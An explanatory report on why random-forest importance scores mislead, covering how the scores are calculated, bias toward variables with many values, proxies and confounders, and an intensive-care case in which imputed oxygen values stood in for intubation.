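# When random-forest variable importance misleads: proxies, confounding and the limits of importance scores as explanations

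## What importance scores in a random forest measure

In a study of deaths in intensive care, *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) found that a random forest and a panel of fifteen clinicians both ranked a measurement of blood oxygen first among the variables, but for different reasons.

A random forest is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by averaging the predictions of many decision trees. Breiman (2001) introduced the method in *Random Forests*, and it is now routinely used in medicine, genetics and many other fields. Each input to the model, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, is a variable. A forest accepts both numbers and categories, assumes nothing about the shape of the relation between a variable and the outcome, and still works when there are more variables than cases. Because nobody can read several hundred trees, software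 summarizes the forest by giving each variable an importance score. The list of variables sorted by score is often the only part of the model that anyone looks at. People tend to read it as a ranking of causes, but whether that is justified depends on how the scores are calculated.

### How a forest grows

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of splits. The algorithm that grows it starts with all the cases in one group, tries every possible cutpoint of every variable (age above 50, age above 51, and so on), and keeps the split that makes outcomes most alike within each of the two new groups. It then splits each new group the same way, stopping when the groups are uniform or too small to divide. A new case follows the splits to one of the final groups, and the tree predicts that group's most common category or, if the outcome is a number, its average.

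Single trees are unstable. A few different patients in the data can change the first split, which changes everything below it. Breiman's remedy was to grow many trees, each with some randomness, and combine them. For each tree, the algorithm resamples the data. From a data set of 1,000 cases, it draws 1,000 times at random, putting each case back after drawing it, so some cases appear two or three times and others never. Then, at every split, it considers only a small random subset of the variables, sometimes just one. Breiman proved an upper limit on a forest's error that falls as the individual trees become more accurate and as their errors become less alike, so the forest can improve even when the randomness makes each tree less accurate. Restricting the variables also affects importance scores, because the strongest variable is unavailable at many splits and the algorithm uses weaker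 ones instead.

The resampling leaves roughly a third of the cases out of each tree's training sample, because the chance that a given case is missed in all *n* draws is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 0.37 for any data set of reasonable size. These out-of-bag cases can be used to test the forest on each patient by combining only the trees grown without that patient. In Breiman's earlier experiments, this check was as accurate as a separate test set of the same size as the original data.

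### Three scores for eight patients

Eight invented patients leave hospital. The outcome is whether each one returns within a month, and the model has two variables, age and smoking.

| Patient | Age | Smokes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | no | no |
| B | 55 | yes | no |
| C | 61 | no | no |
| D | 66 | yes | no |
| E | 72 | yes | yes |
| F | 75 | no | no |
| G | 79 | yes | yes |
| H | 84 | yes | yes |

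This example uses a single tree to keep the arithmetic short, grown on all eight patients with both variables available at every split. The usual measure of how mixed a group is is Gini impurity, 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group that returns. It equals the chance that two patients picked at random from the group, with replacement, have different outcomes. It is 0 for a uniform group and 0.5 for an even mixture. Three of the eight patients return, so the starting impurity is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 0.469.

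Age has seven possible cutpoints, one between each pair of neighbouring ages, and the best is between 66 and 72. None of the four younger patients returns (impurity 0), and three of the four older ones do (2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.375). Each group holds half the patients, so the average impurity after the split is 0.188, a fall of 0.281. Smoking has only one possible split. Three of the five smokers return (impurity 0.48) and none of the three non-smokers does, so the average impurity is 5/8 × 0.48 = 0.3, a fall of 0.169. The tree therefore splits on age first. Among the four older patients, a split on smoking then separates F from the three who return, and the impurity there drops from 0.375 to 0. That group contains half of all the patients, so the drop is multiplied by a half, giving 0.188. The finished tree predicts a return for smokers over 69 and for nobody else.

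Impurity importance, also called Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity, is the sum of these falls in impurity for each variable. Age gets 0.281 and smoking 0.188, or 60% and 40% of the total. A forest averages these sums over all its trees. When the outcome is a number, variance replaces Gini impurity.

Permutation importance measures how much a finished tree's accuracy falls when the values of one variable are shuffled among the cases. For age, we shuffle the ages among the patients, run everyone down the tree again and count the mistakes. (A forest does this with each tree's out-of-bag cases, but this example reuses the eight patients the tree was grown on.) Suppose patients A to H receive the ages 75, 48, 84, 79, 55, 66, 72 and 61. The tree now wrongly predicts that D will return and that E and H will not, so its accuracy falls from 8 out of 8 to 5 out of 8. Another shuffle could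 give a different figure, so it is sensible to average over many. On average, each patient has an even chance of receiving an age above 69. The predictions for the three non-smokers stay the same, but each of the five smokers is misclassified half the time, which makes 2.5 mistakes in eight. The permutation importance of age is therefore 2.5/8 = 0.31. When smoking is shuffled instead, only the predictions for the four older patients can change. E, G and H each have a 3/8 chance of becoming non-smokers, and F has a 5/8 chance of becoming a smoker, which makes 1.75 mistakes on average and an importance of 0.22.

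Shapley importance is calculated for one prediction at a time. The average prediction over the eight patients is 3/8, or 0.375, and the prediction for H is 1, so the method divides the difference of 0.625 between H's age of 84 and the fact that H smokes. If only H's age is known, each of the eight recorded smoking values is substituted in turn. Five of them lead to a prediction of 1, so the average is 0.625. If only H's smoking is known, four of the eight recorded ages lead to a prediction of 1, so the average is 0.5. How much each variable adds depends on which one comes first.

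| Order | Age adds | Smoking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then smoking | 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 |
| Smoking, then age | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125 |
| Average of both orders | 0.375 | 0.25 |

H's Shapley scores are the averages in the bottom row, and they add up to the 0.625 to be explained. For F, who is 75 and does not smoke, the same steps give +0.125 for age and −0.5 for smoking, so F's age raises the prediction and not smoking lowers it by more. Impurity and permutation importance cannot show whether a variable raises or lowers a prediction. Ten variables can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so SHAP, the commonly used software, relies on faster methods than going through every order.

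To rank variables for the whole data set, analysts usually average the absolute Shapley scores over all patients. This gives 0.31 for age and 0.22 for smoking, the same as the permutation scores. The two methods agree here because the tree is simple, predicting a return only when both conditions hold, and makes no mistakes. They generally give different numbers for a real forest, and Shapley scores have their own problems when variables are related.

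### Use, information and effect

People use importance rankings to answer three different questions. They may want to know which variables the fitted model uses, or which variables carry information about the outcome regardless of the model. Often they really want to know which variables would change the outcome if someone altered them.

All three scores are calculated from a fitted model, so they come closest to measuring how much the model uses each variable. A model can use an uninformative variable or leave out an informative one. In *Enhancing Variable Importance in Random Forests*, Vannucci, Siciliano and Saltelli (2024) describe how a single tree may leave out an informative variable altogether because another variable always gives a slightly better split. If that other variable is removed, the omitted one may appear throughout the tree, with no loss of accuracy.

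A forest can also use a variable that carries no information. *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, by the developers of scikit-learn, the standard machine-learning library for Python, shows this with a forest that predicts which *Titanic* passengers survived. The developers added two columns of random values to the data, one with a different number for every passenger and one with only three categories. The forest classified every passenger in its training data correctly but only 81.4% of unseen passengers. Both random columns ranked much higher when permutation importance was calculated on the training passengers than on unseen passengers, where their scores were close to zero. The forest had used them to memorise individual passengers. Requiring at least 20 passengers in each of a tree's final groups mostly fixed this. The random columns lost importance, and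 accuracy on unseen passengers rose slightly, to 83.2%.

To show how much information each variable carries about the outcome, importance scores should be computed on data the model was not trained on. *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* (Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues, 2018) describes removing a variable, training a new forest without it and measuring the drop in accuracy, a more direct check that takes far more computation. The result still depends on the other variables in the model, because one of them may carry much of the same information.

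Neither check shows whether a variable affects the outcome. In one of Breiman's examples, a forest predicted whether each of 435 members of Congress was a Republican or a Democrat from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error rate, and a forest using only that vote had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest using all 16. The vote predicts party well, but nobody would expect a Democrat persuaded to change that vote to become a Republican. Party influences votes, and the forest would give the vote the same score if votes influenced party instead.

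The example of the eight patients has the same problem, though less obviously. Smoking's impurity importance is 0.188 whether smoking damaged the patients' lungs or did them no harm and the smokers happened to live alone, with nobody to look after them. The data record which values occurred together, and all three calculations use only those data. Vannucci and colleagues point out that statisticians have long distinguished models built to predict from models built to explain, but that some researchers still use importance scores from a predictive model to learn how the outcome comes about.

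A proxy is a variable that predicts the outcome because it carries information about another variable, not because it influences the outcome itself. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. In a model without age, shoe size would still get a high importance score and the predictions would be good, even though larger shoes don't improve a child's reading.

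A confounder is a variable that influences both another variable and the outcome, creating an association between them that is not an effect of one on the other. Cold weather, for example, raises heating bills and bursts water pipes. A city's winter months with high heating bills will therefore have more burst pipes, though lowering the bills would not prevent any. A model can use the heating bill as a proxy for the weather, which is the confounder. If the data include the temperature, the forest can use it directly. Otherwise the bill takes its place in the importance ranking, which does not show that the bill is a proxy.

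A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects the outcome. For example, late-evening coffee shortens sleep, and short sleep makes people tired the next day, so hours of sleep is the mediator. If coffee causes tiredness only by shortening sleep, adding it to a model that already includes hours of sleep does not improve the predictions. Coffee may then rank near the bottom for importance, even though skipping it would make people less tired.

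### Why a column of random numbers can rank high

Impurity importance also favours variables with many possible values, even when they have little to do with the outcome. This bias is easier to detect than a proxy, because a proxy helps predict the outcome in unseen cases and a random column does not.

The cause is the search for the best split. A variable with many values gives the algorithm many splits to try, and the algorithm keeps the best one, even if it is best only by chance. In the example of eight patients, a column of distinct random numbers in place of age would put the patients in a random order. The three returning patients can fall in that order in 56 ways, and 16 of these contain a cutpoint that reduces impurity more than smoking does. Noise would therefore beat smoking at the first split more than a quarter of the time. A random yes-or-no column with five yeses and three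 noes, the same proportions as smoking, allows only one split and would beat smoking in only 1 case out of 56.

Categories without a natural order, such as city districts or genetic variants, make matters worse because the algorithm can divide them into any two groups. There is one way to divide two categories, but there are seven ways to divide four, 511 ways to divide ten, and more than half a million ways to divide twenty.

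Statisticians already knew that single trees favour continuous variables and variables with many categories when Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, studied how this preference affects the scores of a whole forest. They simulated data sets of 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five variables: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment the outcome was a coin toss, unrelated to all five variables, so a fair score would have treated them alike. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and the variables with many categories.

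Permutation importance did better. Its average was close to zero for every variable, as it should be, but the scores of variables with many categories varied much more from one data set to the next. A researcher with only one data set could therefore get a score that was far too high or far too low for a meaningless variable with 20 categories.

In the second experiment, Strobl and colleagues made the two-category variable informative and left the other four as noise. At the strongest setting, the outcome occurred in 30% of the cases in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still failed to identify the informative variable. Permutation importance succeeded more often as the signal grew. The table shows the share of simulated data sets in which it ranked the informative variable first, compared with a modified forest that the same researchers recommended.

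| Outcome rate in the two categories | Standard forest | Modified forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With the weakest signal, the standard forest's ranking was no better than a random guess among the five variables, which would be right 20% of the time. The distraction also made its predictions less accurate. With the strongest signal, where no method could get an error rate below 30%, the standard forest's was 40% and the modified forest's was 34%.

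The modified forest chooses the variable for each split by a significance test that accounts for the number of categories, then finds the cutpoint. It also grows each tree on a random 63% of the cases, drawn without repeats. Strobl and colleagues had found that the usual resampling adds its own bias, even with the fairer choice of variable. Repeating some cases and omitting others exaggerates accidental patterns in the sample, and this effect grows with the number of categories.

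How much this bias matters depends on the data. Strobl and colleagues reanalysed an earlier plant genetics study that had used impurity importance to find what predicts chemical editing at 876 sites in RNA. Of its 43 variables, 41 had exactly four categories, and permutation importance from both the standard and the modified forests largely reproduced the earlier ranking. The bias distorts the ranking only when a dataset mixes variable types, as medical records usually do by including sex alongside age, weight and many laboratory values.

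Parr and colleagues grew a random forest to predict how much interest rental advertisements for New York apartments would attract, and added a column of random numbers to the data. The random column ranked above the number of bedrooms by impurity importance, but last by permutation importance on out-of-bag cases. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, found that Shapley scores are also biased when the calculation includes the cases used to grow the trees.

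Nearly twenty years after the simulations, common software still computes impurity importance by default. In the source code of scikit-learn as of July 2026, a fitted forest's built-in score is impurity importance, scaled so that the scores of all variables add up to 1. A note in the code warns that this score can mislead for variables with many unique values and points to a separate function for permutation importance. That function works on whatever cases the user supplies, so a careless user can still run it on the training data. In R, which statisticians also commonly use, the standard package is randomForest. Parr and colleagues attribute its default to speed, since impurity importance takes almost no extra computation once the forest exists, while permutation importance takes more.

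A recent check suggests that little has changed. An AI wrote and published DataScience+'s *Random forest variable importance in R* without human editing, but the post prints its code and output. With version 4.7-1.2 of randomForest, the default call returned only the impurity score. The post's main test used energy records for 2,583 large buildings in Chicago, with five real variables and four columns of noise. A noise column with 50 categories ranked second of the nine by impurity importance, ahead of the buildings' location, size and age, and it ranked second again in all eight repetitions with new random numbers. Permutation importance gave all four noise columns scores below zero.

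## An oxygen measurement that stood for a breathing tube in intensive care

Testing a forest on new patients shows that a column of random numbers doesn't help prediction, but it doesn't expose a proxy, which keeps predicting well as long as the new patients come from the same hospital and the same records. In a 2020 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Gennatas and colleagues found a proxy in a different way. They broke a model of intensive-care deaths into short rules, asked clinicians to judge the risk to the patients each rule described, and examined the rules where those judgments differed most from the recorded deaths.

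### 126 rules and fifteen clinicians

The data came from MIMIC-II, a public database of patients treated at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2008. The study used 24,508 cases, all from patients over 15, and the outcome was death in hospital. Each case had 17 variables, which the researchers chose because they are easy to collect and most severity scores already use them. Thirteen described the patient's condition, including age, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, several blood tests and a coma score. The other four were the type of admission and three diagnoses: AIDS, metastatic cancer and blood cancer. Where a measurement changed over time, the researchers kept the worst value from the first 24 hours.

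Nobody could ask clinicians to judge 24,508 patients one by one, so the researchers used RuleFit, a method that Friedman, one of the study's authors, had published with Popescu in 2008. RuleFit begins by growing many small trees with gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. It then turns every path through a tree into a rule, which is a set of conditions joined by "and", such as age above 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10. A patient who meets all the conditions gets a 1 for that rule, and everyone else gets a 0. The final model is a weighted sum of the rules, with the weights *c* chosen to make this total as small as possible:

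prediction error + λ × (|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + |*c*₃| + …)

The second part is a penalty on the size of the weights, and the constant λ sets how heavy it is. Most rules improve the predictions too little to outweigh the penalty, and their weights drop to exactly zero. Of about 2,000 rules, 126 remained, each with three to five variables. On the 30% of cases that the researchers had set aside for testing, these rules reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, against 67.3% for a random forest. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the deaths that a model classifies correctly and the survivors that it classifies correctly.)

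Fifteen clinicians who worked on hospital wards or in intensive care at the University of California, San Francisco, were then paid $100 to judge the rules. A website showed them one rule at a time, in random order. For each variable in the rule, they saw the median and range among patients who met the rule, next to the same figures for all patients. They rated the group's risk of death on a five-point scale, from 1 for highly decreased to 5 for highly increased, without seeing how many had died. The task took 41 minutes on average.

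Gennatas and colleagues ranked the 126 rules from safest to most dangerous twice, once by the average of the fifteen ratings and once by the share of each rule's patients who had died. The paper's results and methods define the rank difference, the difference between these two ranks, with opposite signs. This report follows the paper's table of disputed rules, which subtracts the clinicians' rank from the observed rank. A negative difference means the clinicians thought the patients were in more danger than they were, and a positive one means they thought the patients were safer than they were.

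The two rankings mostly agreed. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by the clinicians' ratings, the observed death rate rose from each group to the next. They then examined the most disputed 5% of rules at either end, six with differences between −43 and −49 and six with differences of 37 or more. A large difference could mean that the clinicians had misjudged the risk or that something was wrong with the data, and the researchers found both.

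### How gaps in the oxygen record became a signal

One variable in these rules was PaO2/FiO2, the pressure of oxygen in the patient's arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathe. Someone with a pressure of 95 millimetres of mercury while breathing ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, has a ratio of about 450. A patient who needs 50% oxygen to reach the same pressure has a ratio of 190. A low ratio means the lungs are failing to pass oxygen into the blood.

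Calculating the ratio takes a sample of arterial blood, and clinicians do not draw one from everybody. In MIMIC-II the ratio was missing for 54% of patients. Of the patients without a value, 94.2% had no breathing tube. Of the patients with a value, 60.35% had one. In a typical group of 1,000 patients, this makes about 540 without a value, of whom 31 have a tube, and 460 with a value, of whom 278 have a tube. Knowing only whether the ratio exists is therefore a good guide to who is on a ventilator. (The published counts do not quite fit together. The study gives 14,430 patients with missing values, which is 59% of the cases and not 54%. MIMIC-II did not record intubation, so the researchers reconstructed it from a later version of the database, MIMIC-III, and this may explain the mismatch.)

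The researchers imputed each missing ratio as the average of the recorded ones, 332.60. More than half of the patients then had exactly this value, and nearly all of them were breathing without a tube.

This made the average a useful place for a tree to split. A cut slightly above 332.60 puts all the filled-in patients on the lower side, so everyone on the upper side has a measured ratio. Two of the disputed rules used such cuts, one requiring a ratio above 336.67 and the other a ratio above 342.31.

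To a clinician, both rules describe people whose lungs work well. The patients who met the second rule had a median ratio of 496.5, a fast pulse and low blood urea, and clinicians ranked them 39 places safer than they ranked by recorded deaths. The death rates that Gennatas and colleagues report explain why.

| Patients | Share who died |
|---|---|
| Ratio above 336.67, no breathing tube | 0.046 |
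| Ratio above 336.67, breathing tube | 0.13 |
| Everyone who met the disputed rule with the cut at 336.67 | 0.10 |

If 60% of the group have a tube, the expected death rate is 0.6 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.046 = 0.096, which rounds to the observed 0.10. The 60% is the share among all patients with a measured ratio, and the share among those who met the rule may differ because the rule has other conditions. But any share between 59% and 70% would give a death rate that rounds to 0.10. The clinicians were right about the patients they had in mind, who had good oxygen levels and breathed for themselves, but most of the patients who met the rule had a machine breathing for them.

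Small changes in the cut matter here. Another disputed rule, with a rank difference of −44, required a ratio above 318.6. Clinicians would not treat ratios of 319 and 343 as different states of health, but in these data a cut at 318.6 includes every patient with a filled-in value, while a cut at 342.31 includes none of them.

The ratio also carried some information about oxygenation itself. Among all patients with a tube, 19% died, compared with 13% of those whose ratio was above 336.67, so better oxygenation went with better survival, as physiology would suggest. The ratio's importance combined this real signal with its role as a proxy for the tube, and neither the score nor the rank shows how much each contributed.

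Information about intubation still reached the model, although intubation was not one of the 17 variables. Using the reconstructed records, the researchers could predict from a patient's other variables whether the patient had a tube, and were right 97% of the time.

### Other ways to fill the gaps

Gennatas and colleagues credit the point about missing oxygen values to Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who later published their own account in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023). They used MIMIC-II to train a different kind of tree ensemble, which adds up a separate risk curve for each variable so that people can inspect the curves. Predicted risk fell as the oxygen ratio rose, as expected, except for a sudden dip at about 323. In their version of the data, 60% of patients had no ratio and the average of the rest was 323.6. They attribute the gaps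 to clinicians' habit of pinching a fingertip and skipping the blood sample if the colour returns quickly.

The dip barely affects accuracy, because most patients at that point are at low risk. It endangers the few whose measured ratio is about 323. Their lungs are impaired, but they get the same low prediction as patients whose oxygen nobody needed to check. Correcting the curve by hand would not help, since both groups are at the same point on it.

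More elaborate imputation did worse. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate a missing value from the patient's other variables, one of them using a random forest. Both should have given the untested patients high, healthy ratios but gave them lower ones, which reduced the predicted risk for genuinely ill patients across ratios from 0 to 800, not only near the average.

They recommend a code that no real patient can have, such as −1. This protects the patients near the average but does not remove the proxy, because a tree can now separate tested from untested patients with a single cut at zero, and the oxygen ratio will still get the importance. The code is also reliable only while recording habits stay the same. In a set of pneumonia records that Chen and colleagues examined, 91% of patients had a zero in place of a missing heart rate, and nobody had a value between 38 and 125.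 The missing values belonged to patients with normal heart rates. A model trained on these records rated a heart rate of zero as safe and a normal one as risky, because it had no examples of normal heart rates. Its predictions would go wrong as soon as a hospital began recording them.

Missing values can lower an importance score as well as raise it. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) analyses a simple case, a linear regression in which values missing purely at random are replaced with the average. A variable's Shapley score for one patient is then its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average, so a patient whose value was filled in scores zero. With one variable, filling in the average does not change the coefficient, so if 54% of values are missing, the variable's average absolute score falls to 46% of what complete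 data would give. The intensive-care case differed because the values were not missing at random and because a tree, unlike a straight line, can isolate the filled-in value.

Gaps in hospital records are rarely random. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict which values in the MIMIC-II intensive-care records were missing. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen missing value above a randomly chosen recorded one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was above 0.84 for seven of the nine variables with gaps. In another study of intensive-care patients, *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, whether a laboratory test had been done predicted death better than its result did.

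Some researchers therefore add a yes-or-no column for each variable to mark missing values. In *Prediction of Blood Lactate Values in Critically Ill Patients* (2021), these columns made the predictions more accurate than filling gaps with the average alone, but they spoiled the ranking of variables by adding so many entries to it. The researchers settled on clinical rules of thumb combined with each patient's last recorded value. The early-warning system in *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* assumes that a test nobody ordered would have been normal, and its predictions got worse when its developers used estimated values instead. The clinicians surveyed in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning* (2024) mostly relied on the values they had and on medical intuition. The paper recommends models that accept gaps as they are. This avoids invented numbers, but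 such a model can still use a gap as a sign that a patient seemed well.

### A coma score for patients who could not answer

A rule with a rank difference of −43 revealed the second fault in the data. It described patients with a fast pulse, low blood urea, a reasonable oxygen ratio and a very low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye opening, speech and movement from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). The clinicians rated these patients as gravely ill, but far fewer had died than the clinicians expected.

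Patients with a breathing tube cannot speak and are often sedated. The MIMIC-II database gave them the lowest possible coma score, as its maintainers confirmed to Gennatas and colleagues. Of the 1,236 patients with a score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 patients with a tube. If all these patients have a low score, 84% of the low scores belong to patients with tubes, and the combined death rate is 20%. A model that relies on the score would then estimate a 20% risk of death for a patient in a true coma, when the risk is 28%. Earlier work on the database had largely ignored the problem.

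Researchers do not score such patients consistently. In *Comparative performance of APACHE II, SOFA, and Charlson Comorbidity Index*, a study of deaths from sepsis, sedated, intubated patients kept their score from before intubation, or got 15, the best possible, if they had none. The software in *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* ignores scores taken under sedation and uses the last one from before ventilation. The same patient can therefore have the worst score in one dataset and the best in another, and the importance of coma will differ between them for reasons unrelated to patients' brain function.

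The new version of SOFA, a standard score for organ failure, has begun to deal with both faults. It has specific criteria for sedated patients, as Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*. It also accepts an oxygen ratio calculated from a fingertip sensor in place of one from arterial blood. Nearly every intensive-care patient wears such a sensor, so the ratio should have far fewer missing values.

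### The same variable at the top of both lists

Gennatas and colleagues compared two importance rankings. One came from a random forest that predicted death from the 17 variables. The other estimated which variables had driven the clinicians' ratings of the rules. The oxygen ratio came first in both. Someone who saw only the two lists would probably conclude that the forest had learned what clinicians know about lungs, and would trust it more.

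That conclusion doesn't follow, because the importance scores don't show how a variable is connected to the outcome. The clinicians' ratings depended on the ratio because people whose lungs fail to take up oxygen often die. The tree-based predictions depended on it partly because a cut near 332.60 separates patients by whether anyone had drawn arterial blood, which mostly depended on whether they had a breathing tube. Either connection, if strong enough, can put the variable at the top of the ranking.

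The difference matters for individual patients. A clinician would expect a patient with a measured ratio of 400 and no tube to have a low risk of death, and 4.6% of such patients in the records died. A rule that groups together everyone with a measured ratio above 336.67 gives the same patient a risk of about 10%. If the hospital started taking arterial blood from every patient on arrival, having a measurement would no longer indicate a tube, and the model's predictions would get worse, while the clinicians' reasoning would hold as well as before.

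The two rankings were also less independent than they look. The clinicians could respond only to the variables in the rules, and the rules came from trees grown on the faulty data. The oxygen ratio appears in all six of the rules whose danger the clinicians most overrated. A variable that occurs in many rules can influence more ratings, so the oxygen ratio may rank first among the clinicians partly because of which rules the trees produced.

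The evidence that the forest used this proxy is indirect. Gennatas and colleagues traced the proxy by reading the cutpoints in individual rules from boosted trees. The forest used the same filled-in values and the same kind of split, so it very probably used the gaps too. The researchers did not report growing a second forest with intubation as an extra variable. If the oxygen ratio had then dropped in the ranking, the size of the drop would have shown how much of its importance came from the tube.

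### Where the clinicians were wrong

The clinicians underrated two blood tests. Four of the six rules for which they underestimated patients' risk involved high blood urea, which builds up when the kidneys fail, or high bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails. One rule described alert patients with low blood pressure and a median urea of 44 milligrams per decilitre, about three times the level in the healthier groups. The clinicians ranked these patients 37 places safer than they ranked in the records. Earlier studies had linked both substances to death, so the data were probably right.

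The clinicians also seemed to overestimate the risk of old age. Two rules described patients with a median age of about 81 who were alert and had no kidney trouble, and the clinicians ranked both more than 40 places too high for risk. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 does not make death in intensive care much more likely if the body is otherwise working well, and they suggest checking whether such overestimates affect treatment.

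The missing oxygen values make this second finding less certain. In both rules the median oxygen ratio was 332.6, the value used to fill in missing measurements. One rule covered only patients with ratios above 318.6, and few measured values can lie between 318.6 and 332.6, so about half of its patients or more must have had no measurement. These were old people whom nobody had thought ill enough to need an arterial blood sample. The clinicians saw only a middling ratio on the screen and had no way to know that it hadn't been measured. Some of their apparent error about age may therefore come from the same fault in the data that distorted the model.

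### Removing the disputed rules

If clinicians can recognise faulty rules, a model without those rules should work better in new conditions. Gennatas and colleagues sorted the rules into five bands by absolute rank difference and removed the most disputed band, then the next, and so on. They trained each model on MIMIC-II and tested it on three datasets. The first was the 30% of MIMIC-II cases that they had set aside. The second was the same patients in MIMIC-III, for which the database's maintainers had re-extracted many of the values from the raw records. The third was new patients from 2008 to 2012, after the hospital had changed its records software.

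On the set-aside MIMIC-II cases, removing rules only made the predictions worse, as one would expect, because a proxy that works in the training data also works in test data with the same faults. On both MIMIC-III sets, removing the most disputed rules improved the predictions, but keeping only the least disputed band, 53 of the 126 rules, made them worse again. Models with fewer disputed rules also reached their best performance with about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on MIMIC-III.

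A gentler version keeps every rule but changes the penalty in the RuleFit formula. In its simplest form, it multiplies the penalty on each rule's weight by the ratio of the rank difference to the spread of the clinicians' ratings, so the penalty is heaviest on rules where the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the data. The results were similar. The strength of the penalty has to be tuned on data collected elsewhere, because tuning it on records with the same faults would set it to zero.

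Neither version distinguishes faulty rules from faulty clinical judgements. Both penalise the rules about blood urea, where the clinicians were wrong, as well as the rules about oxygen, where the data were wrong. The improvement on MIMIC-III shows that the gains were larger than the losses in this case, but the test was narrow because all the patients came from one hospital and all the clinicians from one university.

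Later studies have repeated the approach with modest results. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied it to children on ventilators to predict which of them would come off successfully 12 hours later. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists judged 46 rules. Dropping the three most disputed rules raised the AUC from 0.791 to 0.799 at a second children's unit, but lowered it slightly, from 0.817 to 0.814, at the unit that supplied the training data. The researchers say the gain is probably too small to matter to patients. The two units belong to the same medical centre, and the researchers chose to drop three rules because that worked best of the several numbers they tried, with no further data to guide the choice.

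Their most disputed rule, which described lightly sedated children 12 hours after intubation, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rule or the clinicians' judgment is right. In the training data, none of these children came off the ventilator successfully in the period studied, yet the clinicians ranked the group among the likeliest to succeed. Among the test patients, 20% succeeded at the same unit and 40% at the second unit, so the zero was partly an accident of the sample. Digitale and colleagues found no serious fault in their data. They also suspect that the clinicians took the 12 hours to mean that the child was already fit to breathe alone, when it only recorded how long the tube had been in.

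Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, drew their rules from a random forest trained on second-by-second monitor readings at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Statistical selection cut 3,198 rules to 389, and review by three clinicians helped cut these to 180, which a panel of 15 then revised. The F1 score combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of emergencies caught. In American patients from MIMIC-III, the final system had an F1 score of 0.53, against 0.48 for the forest at its best setting. But its median warning came 20 minutes before the emergency, compared with 40 minutes for the forest.

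Wang and colleagues dropped a rule for implausibility only if it was also among the least accurate third. This prevents clinicians from mistakenly removing an accurate rule because it seems implausible. But a rule that rests on a good proxy is also accurate, at least in the hospital where it arose, so the filter would keep it too. The later panel might or might not have caught such a rule.

### Confounder, sign of severity or treatment

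Gennatas and colleagues call intubation a hidden confounder. For that to be strictly true, the tube must influence both the oxygen ratio and the chance of death. It certainly influences the ratio, because patients on ventilators have their arterial blood tested more often and the machine changes both the oxygen they breathe and the amount that reaches their blood. Its influence on death is harder to establish, because clinicians insert a tube to keep people alive. Among patients with a good oxygen ratio, those with a tube died almost three times as often as those without (13% against 4.6%), but this difference mainly reflects the illness that led to the tube rather than harm from the tube.

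Adjusting for recorded illness does not remove the problem. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation on deaths among the patients who received it, using MIMIC-III and two European intensive-care databases. After they adjusted for age, sex, organ failure and physiological measurements, ventilation still clearly appeared to raise the death rate in all three databases. They regard this as a near-certain sign that clinicians act on information missing from the records, such as how hard a patient seems to be struggling for breath.

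Plečko and colleagues then tried to find the missing information. They propose showing a doctor two patients who look alike in the records, only one of whom was ventilated, and asking what made the difference. As a trial run, they replaced the doctor with a language model trained on clinical notes. For 2,000 such pairs, they deleted each medical term that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes and checked whether the predicted chance of ventilation fell. They judged 17 of the 20 most frequent terms to be plausible reasons for a difference in treatment, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and bleeding in the skull. Adjusting for these as well did not significantly change the estimated harm. They suspect that the notes mention such conditions too inconsistently to capture what the doctor saw.

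If they are right, the decision to intubate may be the best available record of a bedside judgement that no other variable captures, which would explain why a model gains so much from it. The oxygen ratio would then be a proxy for the tube, and the tube a proxy for how ill the patient looked to the bedside staff. Such a model depends on local practice, so it would predict badly in a hospital that intubates earlier or later. Treatment can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making patients look safer than they are. An earlier model, cited by Gennatas and colleagues, rated pneumonia patients with asthma as safer than others because they received faster care.

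Intubation is also a mediator if the question is how much failing lungs contribute to death, because low oxygen is one reason to insert a tube and the tube then affects survival. Holding intubation constant would remove part of the effect under study. The 17 variables cannot show which role applies to a given patient, because each is the worst value from a 24-hour period, recorded without a time. A low ratio may have been the reason for the tube, or it may have been measured hours after ventilation began.

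## Treatment that made high-risk pneumonia patients look safe

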